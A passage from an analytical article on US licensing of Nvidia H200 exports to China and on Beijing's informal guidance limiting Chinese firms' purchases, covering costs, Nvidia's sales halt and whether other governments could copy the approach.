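The volume cap could also tighten over time. Nvidia can send 600,000 H200s to China only if it has shipped at least 1.2 million for use in the United States. American buyers now want newer systems, so the cap will hardly rise further if it is based on all shipments since the H200's launch, as the wording suggests.

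The testing condition also has a financial purpose. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS still refuses shipments to China by default unless they come from the United States. The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, where the government charges a 25% import tariff on them. A direct charge on sales to China would have been easier to challenge in court, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

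The condition on remote users may be the most awkward one for a Chinese cloud company. Nearly all of Alibaba's cloud customers are in China, so Alibaba would have to give an American exporter a list of the customers who would use the chips, which the exporter would pass to the US government. No US rule requires Microsoft to provide such a list of its American customers. Beijing could object to this disclosure even if it had no chip industry to protect.

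Reuters reported in May 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The approvals cover sales to China, but BIS still refuses by default to license sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. ByteDance could therefore be allowed to install H200s in Beijing but refused the same chips in Malaysia.

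Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's chips also keep using its software, which makes it harder for Huawei to win them over. But the sales can have this effect only if China accepts the chips, and White House adviser David Sacks was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 when BIS posted the rule (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

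### Beijing's instructions to the buyers

BIS publishes its rules, but most of what outsiders know about Beijing's guidance comes from people who spoke to journalists on condition of anonymity.

| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | The internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 | Official statement |
| August 2025 | Officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 | Unnamed sources |
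| September 2025 | The regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a card Nvidia had designed for China | Unnamed sources |
| November 2025 | Officials told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips | Unnamed sources |
| December 2025 | Officials considered making companies buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with their H200s | Unnamed sources |
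| July 2026 | Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training | Press report |
| August 2026 | ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s | Press report |
| November 2026 | Officials had still not approved large imports | Unnamed sources |

The Financial Times published the September 2025 story, and Reuters published the November and December stories. The strictest guidance covered state-funded data centres. Projects less than 30% complete reportedly had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

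It is unclear whether the plan to tie H200s to purchases of Chinese chips became a requirement. The July 2026 guidance seems to have been meant to achieve the same result by limiting the number of H200s and their use. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and companies were to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Officials would struggle to check how each H200 was used, but they may not have needed to, because a company with 10,000 H200s and many more Huawei chips will use the H200s for training anyway, where their advantage is greatest.

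### Why informal guidance can work

Three companies placed about half of the RTX Pro 5500 orders, so Chinese officials can reach about half of the demand by calling them. The officials don't have to define a covered chip, set a threshold or hold a public comment period, and they can change their minds within a week. If ten thousand firms each bought a few servers, officials would have to publish instructions so that the firms knew what to do.

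The companies also have good reason to obey. According to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026), they need permission to import even Nvidia chips that meet American rules, so customs officers can enforce instructions that officials have given only by telephone. The companies depend on the state for much else, too. In 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start, and the next year they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. Given that history, Alibaba is unlikely to test whether a verbal instruction is legally binding.

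Unpublished guidance suits the government in other ways. A company can't easily challenge it in court, and Washington can't easily cite it in a trade dispute. Officials can also keep the threat of a full ban in reserve while they negotiate over American controls.

It also has weaknesses. A company that doesn't know how long an instruction will last can't plan a data centre around it, and may place huge orders in case the rules change. Officials also hear from the same few companies about how badly they need the chips, and the approvals of mid-2026 suggest the officials listened. Some buyers got around the restrictions. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

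The United States has also used informal instructions. Its licence requirement for the H20 began as a private notice to Nvidia. Washington could act that way because Nvidia was the only significant seller, much as Beijing can because it has so few buyers to contact.

### What the guidance cost the buyers

The H200s in Hong Kong give some idea of the cost. They have the computing power of about 600,000 H100s, 50% more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the Nvidia computing power that China bought officially from 2022 to 2025. At $2 an hour each, they would earn about $860 million a month if someone were using them. Moving them into local data centres would be difficult because they would need about 870 megawatts, and Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that Hong Kong can't power them.

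Companies that buy on the unofficial market pay far more than they used to. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. At that price, ten thousand chips would cost about 5 billion yuan more than in 2025. The increase is partly due to Beijing's import limits, but demand has also surged and the United States has made other Nvidia chips harder to get.

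In return, Chinese chip designers gained customers. IDC found that nine of the eleven it tracks shipped more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. But American controls had been pushing Chinese buyers towards Huawei since 2022, and the H20 episode showed them that Washington could suddenly stop a product. Beijing's guidance added to this pressure, so its separate effect on Huawei's sales can't be determined from the totals. The clearest evidence of the guidance's effect is that few H200s reached the mainland, even though Washington had licensed them and the companies wanted them.

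Each government also restricts ways of getting chips that the other leaves open. Washington allows H200 chips into China, but Beijing restricts them. Chinese companies could avoid both governments' restrictions by renting chips abroad, until the American rule of November 2026 limited that too.

### Where sales stand

Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no data centre compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer. The assumption alone is weak evidence that sales there will stop, because Nvidia made the same one in August about the following quarter and then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in China. But this time Colette Kress, the chief financial officer and now also interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products (the family that includes the H100 and H200) to China.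 She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

The most likely explanation is that Beijing refuses to let in the chips already in Hong Kong, and few customers would pay for more chips that they can't install. Nvidia may also prefer to use scarce memory and factory capacity for newer systems that it can sell anywhere else.

The reported stockpile of 600,000 H200s can't have come from that quarter's sales alone. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $18 billion, while the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales would pay for only about 80,000. Either Nvidia sold most of the chips earlier, or it hasn't yet recorded them as sold, or the two people who gave Reuters the figure were wrong.

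Sales could resume quickly if Beijing changed its policy. The June version of the AI Overwatch Act would not have banned the H200, because the chip is below the bill's performance limit. Nvidia's assumption about data centre products does not appear to cover the workstation cards, and some revenue from them may continue, though limited production will keep that revenue far below the value of the orders.

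### Governments without large domestic buyers

Few other governments could do what Beijing did. Singapore is one of Nvidia's largest markets by billing location, and Nvidia billed customers there $10.1 billion in the quarter to July 2025. But Nvidia told investors that the products almost always went elsewhere, and that customers based in the United States accounted for 99% of the revenue from controlled data centre chips billed to Singapore, as Fortune reported. Singapore's government can investigate false declarations by these buyers, but it can't tell Microsoft or Meta which chips to prefer.

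Malaysia has many chips on its territory, but foreign companies own or rent much of the capacity. Its government can still control land, permits, electricity and customs. These give it the most influence before construction begins, when it can require an operator to disclose its tenants before getting a grid connection. However, the operator can still choose Thailand instead at that stage. Once the data centre is running, the operator can't easily leave, but imposing harsh conditions then will put off the next investor.

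Other governments could most easily copy Beijing's practice of attaching conditions to public money. A government that helps pay for a data centre can require it to report its customers, accept inspections or reserve time for universities, whoever owns the chips. The sums are modest by the industry's standards. Epoch AI's figure of 15% for "sovereign AI" implies about $29 billion of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the year to January 2026. That is less than Microsoft alone spent, and it was spread across many countries and came partly from private firms. Governments could get better terms by buying together, but they would have to agree on where to put the machines.

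Other governments could not copy Beijing's instruction to buy domestic chips, because almost none of them has a domestic supplier like Huawei. If the French government told French companies to stop buying from Nvidia, the companies would buy from another American designer or rent from an American cloud company. Beijing could direct demand to Chinese suppliers and largely prevent foreign cloud companies from meeting that demand instead.

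Even with buyers as large as China's, Beijing had little power over Nvidia. Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, yet Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026 with hardly any data centre sales there, because other customers bought everything it could make. Beijing's control over its buyers was far more useful for building up Huawei than for getting better terms from Nvidia. While chips are scarce, a smaller country that refused to buy would neither build up a domestic chipmaker nor get better terms.
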